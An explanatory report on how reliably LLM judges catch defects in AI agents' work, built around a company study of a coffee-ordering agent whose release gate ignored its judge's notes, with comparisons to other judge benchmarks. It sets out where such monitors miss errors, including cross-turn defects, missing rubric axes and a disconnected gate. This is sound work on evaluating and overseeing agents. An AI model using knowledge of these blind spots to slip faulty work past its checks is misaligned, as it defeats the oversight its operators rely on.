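# How Reliably LLM Judges Catch Defects in AI Agents' Work, Including Bugs That Span Several Turns

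## Judges, defects and catch rates

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. It becomes an *agent* when a company gives it tools, such as a menu search and a payment system, and lets it act for customers. Somebody has to check the agent's work, and people are slow at it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label feedback from five models on 366 student programs.

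Many companies therefore prompt a second language model, called an *LLM judge*, to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. It costs little per conversation and can read all of them. Whether it can replace a human reader depends largely on its *catch rate*, the share of the agent's real defects that it flags, which statisticians call recall or sensitivity. A *defect* is agent behaviour that a reviewer or an exact check confirms as wrong. Studies of judges more often report how frequently the judge agrees with people, a different measure that usually makes the judge look better. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a catch rate of well under a quarter for the automatic check on one deployed ordering agent.

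### One order, turn by turn

The agent in that study takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. It searches a menu, changes a cart, answers product questions, and places an order only after the customer confirms. In one script from the corpus, the customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then asks to confirm the order. The example below follows that script, but the prices, tool calls and fault are invented.

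A customer asks for a flat white and its price. The agent searches the menu, finds the drink at $6, and uses the cart tool to store one. It replies with the total and offers to place the order. Over the next two turns, the customer asks how much caffeine the drink contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte. The agent looks up each drink and answers, leaving the flat white in the cart. The customer then tells the agent to go ahead and confirm the order. The agent wrongly takes the order to be the latte they just discussed. It calls the cart tool with one latte at $6.50, which overwrites the flat white, then calls the order tool and replies that the order is confirmed at $6.50.

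A *turn* is one user message and the agent's reply, with any tool calls made in between, so this conversation has four turns. A *step* is one tool call and its result. This conversation has six steps, two each in the first and last turns and one each in the second and third. The *trajectory*, which practitioners often call a trace, is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

The last turn contains a request to confirm, a cart with one latte, an order for one latte and a reply that matches both, but nothing that shows which drink the customer wanted. A reader can find the defect only by comparing the last turn with the first, so it is a *cross-turn defect*. If the agent had instead answered the caffeine question in Vietnamese, in a conversation otherwise in English, that turn alone would have been enough to show the mistake, making it a *turn-local defect*.

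### What the judge reads and returns

He and colleagues define an LLM judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For the coffee order, the type would be "point-wise", meaning that the judge assesses one conversation without ranking it against another. The item would be the trajectory, or whatever part of it the company passes to the judge. A reference might state the correct final order, though many judges work without one.

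The criteria usually take the form of a *rubric*, a list of named qualities, or *rubric axes*, that the judge must score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical prompt. It contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. The judge in the ordering-agent study had three axes: intent, brand voice and personalization. It returned a pass or fail on each with a written reason, and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug.

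Such a judge could easily pass the latte order on every axis, because the customer asked for confirmation and got it, the reply was friendly, and the exchange didn't call for personal treatment. Even if the judge noticed the swapped drink, it might have no obvious axis on which to record the error.

A judge's errors are easier to count when it gives pass/fail verdicts than when it gives ratings. Counting misses from ratings requires a cut-off, and moving the cut-off changes the count. The hamel.dev guide *AI Evals*, written for engineers who build such checks, recommends pass/fail because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective and annotators tend to choose the middle of a scale.

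The *gate* is the automatic pass or fail verdict that can block a release. It may use the judge's scores, combine them with other tests (such as whether the agent crashed), or ignore them, as the ordering agent's gate did. The judge and the gate can therefore have different catch rates on the same conversations.

### Counting the errors

Suppose human reviewers read 100 conversations and find defects in 10. The *prevalence*, or true share of defective conversations, is 10%. The table compares three imaginary judges on these conversations. One passes everything, one flags everything, and a selective one flags 15 conversations, of which 6 are defective.

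| | Passes everything | Flags everything | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective conversations flagged (of 10) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sound conversations flagged (of 90) | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Specificity | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined | 10% | 40% |
| Agreement with the reviewers | 90% | 10% | 87% |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share it passes, so the two add up to 100%. *Precision* is the share of flags that point to real defects. It is undefined for a judge that never flags anything.

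The judge that passes everything agrees with the reviewers on 90 of 100 conversations but catches none of the 10 defects. The judge that flags everything catches all 10 but is no more useful, because someone must still read all 100 conversations. The selective judge is useful because a reviewer who reads only the 15 conversations it flags finds 6 of the defects. It agrees with the reviewers on 87 conversations, which is fewer than the judge that passes everything.

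Agreement equals prevalence times catch rate, plus the share of sound runs times specificity. For the selective judge, that gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.87. At 10% prevalence, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% adds only ten points of agreement, and a judge can lose those ten points by wrongly flagging one in nine sound runs.

Precision also depends on how common defects are. If the selective judge reviews 1,000 conversations containing the same 10 defects, with its catch rate and false-alarm rate unchanged, it still catches 6 but raises 99 false alarms, and its precision falls from 40% to about 6%. According to hamel.dev, even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of unnecessary review when failures are rare.

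Catch rates also depend on the unit counted, so percentages based on different units are not directly comparable. One conversation can contain two defects, and a judge can flag a conversation for the wrong reason. If the judge marks the latte order down for its tone, a count by conversation still includes it as a catch, even though the judge's reason doesn't mention that the customer got the wrong drink. Zhang and colleagues count some results by round (one complete generated conversation), some by individual defect and some by *pattern*, a defect that recurs across rounds, scenario families or languages.

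### Why agreement came first

The practice of reporting agreement dates from when judges were used to predict which answers people would prefer, rather than to find defects. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare chat assistants by how well users liked their responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, which have no answer key. Standard benchmarks with short, checkable answers could not separate the assistants users liked from the ones they didn't. Collecting human votes was slow and expensive, but a judge whose choices matched people's could replace them.

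They tested this with MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. On MT-bench, 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students, contributed to about 3,000 votes. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one from each kind being compared, give the same verdict on a random question. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%. This was a good result for ranking chatbots, and much later practice relies on it.

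A preference judgment only compares answers, however, so a judge can correctly pick the better of two answers when both are wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) separates preference evaluation, which estimates how often one model beats another, from accuracy evaluation, which estimates how often a model is right. Checking an agent's work is accuracy evaluation, because the customer receives a single order and has no alternative to compare it with.

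The 2023 paper also includes an example of GPT-4 accepting a wrong answer. The correct total cost for a pile of books was $280, but one assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 picked $295, arguably the better answer, and declared it correct, although it reached $280 when asked the question separately. Across ten maths questions, each judged twice with the answers in swapped positions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, and showing it its own independent solution as a reference cut it to 3. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence about the error rate of a current judge, but they show that a judge can agree closely with human preferences and still miss many mistakes.

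### When "positive" means "correct"

Papers that measure missed errors can be hard to compare, because "positive" refers to different outcomes in different papers. In medicine a positive test means disease, and hamel.dev likewise uses "positive" for the presence of an error. Its true positive rate is therefore the catch rate. If people identify ten failures and the judge catches eight of them, the rate is 80%.

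Jain and colleagues, who had 14 models judge feedback on faulty high-school Python programs, instead treat valid feedback as the positive case. Their true positive rate is the share of valid feedback that the judge passed, and it was above 96% for most judges. The catch rate for defects is their true negative rate, which was typically below 25%.

Their data also show how the arithmetic of agreement plays out in practice. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a 96% pass rate on valid feedback and a 25% catch rate would agree with the human experts on about 91% of items, slightly less than one that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate of the 14, at 53.5%, and the lowest pass rate on valid feedback, at 83.8%. By the same calculation its agreement would be only about 82%. A team that chose its judge by agreement would have rejected the best detector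 in the set. (These are models from 2025 and earlier, and the task was judging feedback on code, so the percentages do not carry over directly to current judges of agents.)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also treats "correct" as positive, as does Fiedler. Lee and colleagues define specificity as the chance that the judge recognises an incorrect response. By that definition, a judge that passes everything has a specificity of zero, rather than the 100% shown in the table above. They use this judge as their extreme case, in which a model gets a perfect score whatever its true accuracy.

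Fiedler uses a summary measure called Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is the same whichever class is called positive, because switching the labels only swaps sensitivity and specificity. For defects, J is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0 for both the judge that passes everything and the judge that flags everything, and 0.5 for the selective judge.

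### What can serve as the truth

All of these measures need independent labels showing which runs are defective. *Human review* is the most general source of labels because a person can notice a fault that nobody anticipated, but people can also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 rounds from the transcripts alone, without the judge's scores, and the two agreed on 90% of the rounds. Because defects were rare, chance alone would have produced 74% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

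One annotator flagged 15 rounds and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disputed rounds, one annotator had caught a genuine defect that the other had missed. If the eight shared flags were also genuine, the two annotators found 15 defects between them, and one of them found at most nine. A single reviewer's list of defects is therefore probably incomplete. This can distort a judge's catch rate in either direction, because the judge may also have missed the unlisted defects, or may have flagged some of them and had those flags counted as false alarms.

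Checking the *database state* is more objective but narrower in scope. For the coffee order, a program compares the stored order with the one the customer asked for, finds a latte instead of a flat white, and fails the run. τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools to serve users, scores runs this way. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong end state does not show where in the conversation the agent went wrong. Someone must also specify the right end state in advance, and the check cannot detect faults that don't change the records, such as a false statement about caffeine.

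The remaining option is a *planted fault*. An experimenter takes a sound conversation, changes one thing, such as the drink in the final order, and gives the judge both versions. The experimenter then knows what is wrong and in which turn. Paired discrimination is the judge's flag rate on the altered copies minus its flag rate on the sound originals. But the experimenter chooses which faults to plant and how conspicuous to make them, and an agent's own mistakes may be subtler. Planted faults also cannot show how common faults are in real use, a limit that hamel.dev notes for synthetic test data in general.

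## A deployed ordering agent: what its judge caught and where the rest was lost

Zhang, Wang and Lei work for Lumivate, the company that makes the coffee-ordering agent. Their June 2026 study compares the problems caught by the agent's built-in judge with those human reviewers found in the full transcripts. In one batch of test conversations, the judge caught 22% of the recurring problems. In another, the automatic gate caught none. But in more than a hundred notes in the company's logs, the judge described a problem with the cart or the confirmation, and the gate passed every one of those conversations. The 0% is therefore the gate's catch rate, and the judge's own catch rate remains unknown.

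### The agent and its test conversations

The agent combines a language model with a good deal of ordinary code. According to *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a companion paper on the same agent, code matches the customer's words to menu items, recalculates prices on the server, checks items against an allergen blocklist and applies fixed rules for escalating a request. The model interprets what the customer wants by choosing which tool to call, and no separate component classifies the request first. The agent runs on PydanticAI, a framework for building agents.

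The agent may not place an order until the customer explicitly confirms it, a rule that comes up throughout the study. Zhang and colleagues call this rule the "confirm gate". It is part of the agent, whereas the release gate is part of the testing system. If the rule is too loose, the agent places orders that nobody confirmed, and if it is too strict, no order goes through even after the customer says "confirm".

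A generator, rather than real customers, produced the conversations. Each had five to nine user turns, enough for something said early on to matter later. The scripts belonged to scenario families such as complicated dietary needs, conflicting order details and cancellations. The sampling was deliberately adversarial, with more of the difficult families than ordinary trade would include. A typical round (one conversation) took 73 seconds to run, so the company could produce hundreds of them quickly.

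### From transcript to verdict

The judge wrote any note about a suspected bug in a field separate from its scores on the three rubric axes. A file called the regression ledger collected cases automatically so the company could revisit them.

The gate failed a round if the agent stopped responding or if the round broke a hard assertion (a pass-or-fail condition written in code). It did not use the judge's scores or the suspected-bug field, so a round could pass even if the judge marked it down on every axis and described what had gone wrong.

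Suppose the judge writes "customer wanted a flat white, agent ordered a latte" in the suspected-bug field for the customer who asked for a flat white and got a latte. The judge has no axis for a wrong cart, so it lowers the brand voice score. The gate checks only that the agent replied and that no assertion failed, so it passes the round. Anyone who looks only at the gate sees a successful order, even though the log contains an accurate description of the mistake.

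A study of this system could therefore count a defect as caught in at least three ways: the judge wrote a note about it, the judge gave a low score, or the gate failed the round. Zhang and colleagues do not consistently distinguish between these, which is much of the reason their results are hard to interpret.

### How the reviewers found defects

The reviewers read the transcripts and listed a defect as a pattern when they saw it repeatedly. This rule helps keep one-off oddities and reviewer mistakes off the list, but it also leaves out any serious fault that occurred only once. Each pattern counts once, however many customers it would affect, so the share of patterns the judge catches does not give the chance that it will flag a particular bad conversation.

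The three batches were reviewed differently. A single analyst decided what was a defect in the 100-round batch, which supplies the best-known result. The third batch had a two-stage review. A "proposer" listed 147 suspected defects, then an independent "verifier" tried to refute each one before accepting it. The verifier confirmed 85, explicitly refuted 22, and left the other 40 unresolved.

It isn't clear whether people filled both reviewer roles in the third batch. Zhang and colleagues describe their ground truth as human review, and they call the two annotators of a separate 80-round sample "humans". But the role names, "proposer" and "verifier", are also common names for language models in automated pipelines. If models filled these roles, that batch compares one set of models with another.

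### The reported catch rates

The main counts below have 95% Wilson intervals. Each interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count, and it is wide when the count is small.

| Batch | Unit | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Patterns the judge caught | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6.3% to 54.7% |
| Second | Defects caught | 0 of 23 (0%) | 0% to 14.3% |
| Second | Rounds the gate failed | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0% to 3.7% |
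| Third | Suspected defects the verifier confirmed | 85 of 147 (58%) | 49.7% to 65.5% |

Only the rows for the nine patterns and the 23 defects show catch rates. The 0 of 100 is the share of all rounds, sound or defective, that the gate failed. The 85 of 147 is the share of one reviewer's suspicions that another reviewer confirmed, so it doesn't measure the judge's performance.

Zhang and colleagues also give a pooled figure of 18% for patterns. The "one in five" in their title falls between this and the first batch's 22%, and they later use the same range in a formula for correcting defect rates. The defects the judge caught tended to be visible in a single turn, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language.

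They say the judge surfaces "well under a quarter" of the systematic problems. The first batch alone can't support this, because two of nine is only just under a quarter and the interval extends past one half. A judge that catches half of the patterns could have produced the same count. The interval also assumes that the nine patterns are a random sample of the agent's problems, but they came from scenarios chosen for their difficulty, which adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

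The gate caught none of the 23 distinct defects in the second batch of 100 rounds, where the reviewer also identified seven new patterns that cut across scenarios. The gate had no way of responding to these defects unless they caused a hang or broke an assertion, so another thousand similar rounds would be expected to give another zero. The upper end of the interval for the catch rate is 14.3%, which makes this batch look like much stronger evidence, but the intervals only account for chance, and chance did not produce the zero.

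### Where the judge's observations went

Zhang and colleagues used a script to trace what happened to the judge's notes in a different set of 220 rounds. The script worked from the logged fields, without human labelling.

| Stage | Rounds |
|---|---|
| In the corpus | 220 |
| With a suspected-bug note | 125 |
| With a note about a confirmation or cart defect | 114 |
| Of those, recorded under brand voice | 113 |
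| Failed by the gate | 0 |

The judge wrote a note on 57% of the 220 rounds. The script sorted the notes by theme, and about nine in ten, from 114 rounds, described a problem with the confirmation rule or the state of the cart. The judge recorded the problem under brand voice in all but one of those 114 rounds. The gate failed none of the 220 rounds.

An earlier corpus of 381 rounds gave the same result at the last stage. Across both corpora, the agent responded and the judge left a note in 269 rounds, and the gate failed none of them. This is the study's most secure finding because it doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion or on the notes being correct. It shows only that a note had no effect on the verdict.

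Recording a cart fault under brand voice misleads whoever reads the scores. A product manager who sees brand-voice failures rising will probably look at the agent's tone, and may ask for a friendlier prompt, when the fault is that customers can't place their orders. Disconnecting the gate misleads whoever relies on the pass rate. Even if the judge had labeled all 114 rounds correctly, the number of gate failures would still have been zero.

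### A rubric with missing axes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the mislabelling to the rubric. They sorted 30 patterns by the kind of behaviour at fault and found that 15 had no matching axis. These included failures to keep track of the order's state, obey guardrails and recover from errors. A judge that can only report faults as problems with intent, brand voice or personalization has to put these under the wrong axis or leave them out.

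This explains some of the misses, though perhaps fewer than the study suggests. According to the abstract, "most defects" fall in areas the rubric lacks, but only half of the patterns do (15 of 30). A count of individual defects could give a different share. The rubric had an axis for each of the other 15 patterns. If the pooled catch rate of 18% held for these 30 patterns, the judge would have caught five or six of them, and at least nine of those it missed would have had an axis.

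A confirmation failure also arguably fits the existing rubric, since a customer who says "confirm" and gets no order has plainly not had their intent met. In the example conversations they discuss, Zhang and colleagues treat brand voice as the only label available to the judge. The prompt's definition of intent may therefore have mattered as much as the number of axes, and rewriting that definition would be easier than adding four axes.

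They propose adding four axes: state tracking, guardrails, recovery and safety. They would also connect these axes and the suspected-bug note to the gate, so that a failure on any of them could fail the round. They call this the easiest fix likely to have a large effect, since the judge already writes the notes. They have not tested it. To do so, they suggest adding the axes, running the new judge on a batch that people have labelled, and measuring how many of the missed defects it catches.

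They expect the new axes in that experiment to correct the labels on guardrail failures but to recover few of the missed cross-turn defects, because the judge needs to compare turns to catch those. This prediction fits poorly with their main conclusion that the failure is "routing, not perception". If the judge already described most cross-turn defects and only lacked somewhere to record them, the new axes should recover most of them. Recovering only a few would mean that the judge fails to detect the rest.

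The two could both be true if many confirmation failures are visible within a single turn, as when the customer says "confirm" and the agent calls no order tool. The judge might describe many of these faults while missing a wrong item that entered the cart four turns earlier. The study's "confirmation or cart" theme combines both kinds, so we can't tell from the 114 notes which kind the judge is good at catching.

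### What the 0% can be used for

Lumivate's gate failed 0 of the 100 rounds, and it would have done so whatever its judge wrote. A perfect judge, which described every defect and never raised a false alarm, would have produced the same result as one that wrote random words. The result therefore doesn't measure how well language models detect defects, and it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that they detect none.

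A company can run a judge on every conversation and store its output, yet release software based on a verdict that doesn't use that output. A 0% failure rate would then look the same as one from a flawless agent. To expose the problem, it would have been enough to take a conversation with an obvious defect, confirm that the judge flags it, and check whether the gate's verdict changes.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the disconnection in their abstract, but they are less careful in their discussion of possible errors. There they say the 0 of 23 was measured on the judge's "actual flags", which suggests that the judge itself left no notes. That would be surprising, because the judge left notes on more than half of the 220 rounds, and at the same rate it would have left them on nearly 60 of the 100. If "flags" means gate failures, the phrase attributes the gate's behaviour to the judge.

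### Whether the notes were right

The study did not measure the judge's catch rate or false-alarm rate, because nobody compared the judge's notes with human labels round by round. Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim is that the judge had already made the right observation on a majority of defective rounds, but the logs only contain notes on a majority of *all* rounds. It is unknown how many of the 125 rounds with a note contained the defect described, or how many of the 95 without one were defective.

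Two other pieces of evidence give a rough idea, and they point in opposite directions.

Two annotators labelled a sample of 80 rounds, and their labels suggest that the judge raised many false alarms. At least one of them flagged 16 rounds, or 20%. If the sample is typical, about 44 of the 220 rounds were defective. Even if the judge had left a note on all 44, its other 81 notes would be on rounds that neither annotator would have flagged. Its precision would be at most 35%, and its false-alarm rate at least 46%.

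An incident that Zhang and colleagues describe in the companion paper suggests that many of the notes were correct. The agent had occasionally been placing orders without confirmation, and a batch of fixes to the confirmation rule overcorrected. The agent then frequently refused to place confirmed orders, and on roughly half of the rounds in the affected period an explicit "confirm" led to no order. The judge's notes mention a confirmation or cart defect on 52% of the 220 rounds. If those rounds come from the same period, an accurate judge would have noted such defects at about that rate.

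The companion paper gives no dates for the affected period, so the match may be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge's overall signal barely moved and that only exhaustive human review caught the fault. If the match is not a coincidence, counting the notes that contain the word "confirm" might also have caught it, and much sooner, because the notes were already in the log.

The researchers seem to have the data needed to settle the question. They hid the judge's notes from the two annotators of the 80 rounds, so they must still have those notes and could compare them with the annotators' labels. With only 16 flagged rounds, the catch rate would be imprecise, but the 64 unflagged rounds would give a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate.

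That estimate matters for the proposed fix because a gate that failed every round with a suspected-bug note would have failed 57% of the 220 rounds. If most of the notes were right, the company would have learned that its agent was badly broken. But if only a third were right, the gate would have blocked every release, and the engineers would soon have switched the connection off again.

### Two batches that do not fit together

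Zhang and colleagues report that two patterns were caught in the first batch, but that none of the 100 rounds in the second batch were flagged, even though the second batch includes all the rounds in the first. They do not reconcile the two results.

The lists of defects could explain part of the difference. The second batch's seven patterns are new, so the two that the judge caught in the first batch might not be among them or among the 23 defects. But this doesn't explain how a judge could catch two patterns without flagging any of the rounds in which they occurred.

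A change in what counts as a catch would explain the drop from 22% to 0%. In the first batch, a catch may mean an entry in the regression ledger, which Zhang and colleagues describe at one point as the judge's own automatically captured output. In the second batch, it seems to mean a failure at the gate. If a catch meant a gate failure in both batches, the first batch should be 0 of 9. If it meant a ledger entry in both, the second batch should include some catches. The two percentages would then describe different parts of the testing system and could not be meaningfully compared.

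The judge's 22% catch rate is hard to check because the study uses "ledger" in some places for the cases the judge recorded and in others for the cases people confirmed. Calculating a catch rate requires both lists, kept separate. If cases that people added to the ledger were counted as the judge's catches, even 22% would be too high.

### How solid the human labels are

The count of 23 defects depends on one analyst's judgment and on the rule that a defect must recur before it becomes a pattern. In the third batch, the verifier declined to confirm 62 of the 147 suspected defects, or 42%. If the same proportion of the 23 failed a similar check, about 13 would remain. The gate would still have caught none of them, but the interval for its catch rate would extend to about 23%.

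Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling errors cannot have created the gap between the judge and the reviewers, because people mostly err by overlooking defects. Their double annotation supports this for the 80 rounds they sampled, but it isn't true in general. When a reviewer wrongly reports a defect and the judge correctly reports none, the comparison counts it as a miss by the judge. This makes no difference to a gate that ignores the judge, but it could affect the first batch, where the numbers are tiny. If three of the nine patterns were mistakes and the judge's two catches were both real, its catch rate would rise from 22% (two of nine) to 33% (two of six).

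They plan to have the 100 rounds labelled again, with the disagreements resolved, for a later version of the paper. They also plan a set of about 200 labelled turns to measure how often the judge is right about turns without defects.

### One company, one agent

All the data come from one company's study of its own product, with one judge model and one rubric. The researchers could see the gate's code and the raw logs, which an outsider could not, and the result is unflattering to their testing system. But their paper recommends a different kind of test, and the judge's failure is part of the case for it. The logs and scripts are in the company's project repository, and the researchers say they have released the annotation kit, including the codebook.

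The agent served one bilingual merchant in these tests. Zhang and colleagues expect the general shape of the result to hold elsewhere, but not the percentages. They seem right about the percentages. The shape is less certain, because other companies' gates may well use their judges' scores, and one company's setup doesn't show how common the fault is.

The choice of scenarios also matters, because the generator favoured families in which problems develop over several turns, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system handles these defects worst. They say that in real traffic more defects would be visible in a single turn, so the gate would catch a larger share. The first claim is plausible, but the second can't be true of the gate they describe, which would pass an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language as readily as a wrong cart. It could be true of the judge's notes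 and scores, and a study based on those would probably find a higher catch rate with real customers than with these scripts.

### The companion paper and later work

The companion paper uses the same 100-round batch, so its 0 of 23 figure is not independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues say they use the figure only as motivation and that none of that paper's claims depend on it.

The companion paper adds an experiment on how an overall score can hide a fault. The researchers wrote 238 tests of the agent's ordinary code, grouped by component, none of which calls a language model. They broke one component at a time. When they disabled escalation, half of the escalation tests failed, but the overall pass rate fell by only 4.6 percentage points. Across six such faults, the overall pass rate fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the pass rate for the broken component's tests fell by 25 to 91 points.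 A seventh fault, in the code that recognises menu items, affected so many other components that the overall pass rate fell by 26 points.

The experiment shows how a company that watches only one average can overlook a fault that has disabled an entire function. It does not measure how well the judge reads a transcript. As the researchers point out, tests written for a component can be expected to fail when someone breaks that component.

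It also suggests a remedy for the confirmation incident that needs no judge. A program can check from the tool calls whether an explicit "confirm" led to an order. At the time of the paper, the group of tests where this check belongs was empty, and the suite reported it as uncovered instead of scoring it 100%. The release gate does respond to hard assertions, so the check could presumably have been added there too, and the gate would then have failed about half of the affected rounds.

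Such tests catch only the bugs that someone thought to test for. When the researchers reintroduced two real bugs from the agent's history, the suite missed both because no test covered the behaviour involved.

Other researchers cite the judge study in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (September 2026), but as of early October 2026 no independent replication appears to have been published.

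## Catch rates on other agents whose runs people have labelled

The ordering agent's judge caught 22% of the recurring problems in one batch, which is low compared with judges of other agents. In a 2026 study of agents that operate phones, 30 judges caught between 60% and 94% of the runs that people had labelled as failures. But those judges had an easier task, because they only had to say whether a run had achieved its goal, and a correct "no" counted as a catch whatever the judge's reason. When researchers asked judges about one kind of mistake, or about mistakes in a strong model's answers, catch rates often fell below 40%.

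Judges with high catch rates also tended to raise many false alarms. The phone judge that caught 94% of the failures also marked 36% of the successful runs as failures.

### Errors in single answers

Researchers were finding low catch rates before agents came into wide use. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, asked 12 models whether each of 900 answers contained an error. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both 2023 models, had written the answers for three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking each part of a claim against some evidence, and deciding whether a factual question can be answered. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the answers. The table gives the share of faulty answers that two of the strongest judges of the time flagged, and the share that human experts flagged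 in a smaller sample.

| Judge | Author of the faulty answers | Maths problems | Claim checking | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | Llama 2 70B | 87% | 55% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 36% | 39% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | 73% | 33% | 13% |
| Human experts | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 82% | 96% | 86% |

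On two of the tasks, GPT-4 caught about one in eight of the faulty answers from an earlier version of itself, while the experts caught about nine in ten. It did far better on Llama 2's answers. GPT-4 may be bad at spotting the kinds of mistake it makes itself. If Llama 2's mistakes were just easier to spot because it is a weaker model, Claude 3 Opus should also have caught more of them, but on two of the three tasks it caught a smaller share of Llama 2's mistakes than of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 does tend to miss its own kinds of mistake, a company that uses the same model as both agent and judge will catch fewer defects. Two judges and three tasks are too few to be sure.

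GPT-4 also flagged very little, but when it did flag one of GPT-4's answers, it was right 88% to 95% of the time. Llama 2 70B, a weaker judge, caught 83% of GPT-4's faulty answers on claim checking, but its precision there implies that it also flagged about 85% of the sound ones, which is no better than guessing. Across the 12 models, the stronger ones tended to have higher precision and lower catch rates. Kamoi and colleagues found that detection did not improve when they asked a judge the same question several times, pooled several models' verdicts, or gave the judge written evaluation steps.

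Pooling worked a little better for Jain and colleagues, whose judges typically caught under a quarter of the invalid feedback on student programs. A majority vote of their 14 judges caught only 19.2% of it. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. About one in three of the panel's rejections would be correct, against about one in five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest catch rate of any single judge. Which is better depends on whether a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary review.

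Some recent judges still miss defects more often than they raise false flags. In *UDHRBench*, a human rights benchmark published in October 2026, this was true of Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-language model from Qatar. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false flags by about twenty to one with one prompt, and by about five to one when the prompt included worked examples. Its safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the answers that contained violations, so some of the worst cases got no verdict. ChatGPT wrongly flagged more answers than it missed. These comparisons use error counts, which depend on how many of the answers contained violations, so they show which error each judge made more often but not its catch rate.

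### Whether the run succeeded

An agent's run is much longer than a single answer, but a judge can often tell from the end of the run whether the agent reached its goal.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, on tasks such as finding a phone in an online marketplace and posting an offer. Six experts decided whether each run had succeeded. On a subset that a second annotator also labelled, the two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. The 12 LLM judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

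The results treat success as the positive case, so a judge's precision is the share of the runs it passed that had succeeded. The most precise of the 12 judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and wrongly failed 16.9% of the successful runs. The share of failures it caught depends on how many of the runs succeeded. A judge that passed runs at random would have a precision equal to the success rate. The least precise judge scored 52.5%, so unless it did worse than chance, at most 52.5% of the runs succeeded. At that success rate, the GPT-4o judge would have caught 60% of the failures. If only 30% of the runs succeeded, it would have caught about 85%.

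Lù and colleagues also scored the rule-based checks that came with the original web tasks, which many researchers treat as correct. These checks wrongly failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For instance, a rule may accept only one listing when the agent found another that suited the user equally well. When a study relies on a check that wrongly fails a run, it counts a judge's correct pass as a missed defect and understates the judge's catch rate. The built-in checker for AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, was better. It agreed with human labels on 94.6% of runs, slightly more than the best of three LLM judges in the same comparison.

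That comparison comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, who collected 931 runs by four agents on 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students on each, and discussed their disagreements. Before discussion, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. They found that 439 runs (47%) had failed.

The researchers combined six judging methods with five models from 2025, making 30 judges. Their results are detailed enough to calculate how often each judge caught a failure and how often it marked a successful run as a failure. The table shows five of these judges. SPA-Bench and A3 are phone-agent benchmarks whose judging methods the researchers borrowed, and the simple method is their own.

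| Method | Model | Failed runs caught | Successful runs wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 4% |
| SPA-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 5% |
| SPA-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 2% |
| SPA-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 22% |
| A3, by sub-goal | GPT-5-mini | 94% | 36% |

Half of the 30 judges caught more than about 85% of the failures. The three SPA-Bench rows differ only in the model, with the same instructions and screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught one and a half times as many failures as Qwen2.5-VL, but it wrongly failed about twelve times as many successful runs. The method matters too. The A3 judge splits the task into sub-goals and looks for evidence of each one. This probably makes it stricter, because a run can fall short on any sub-goal, including one the judge wrongly added.

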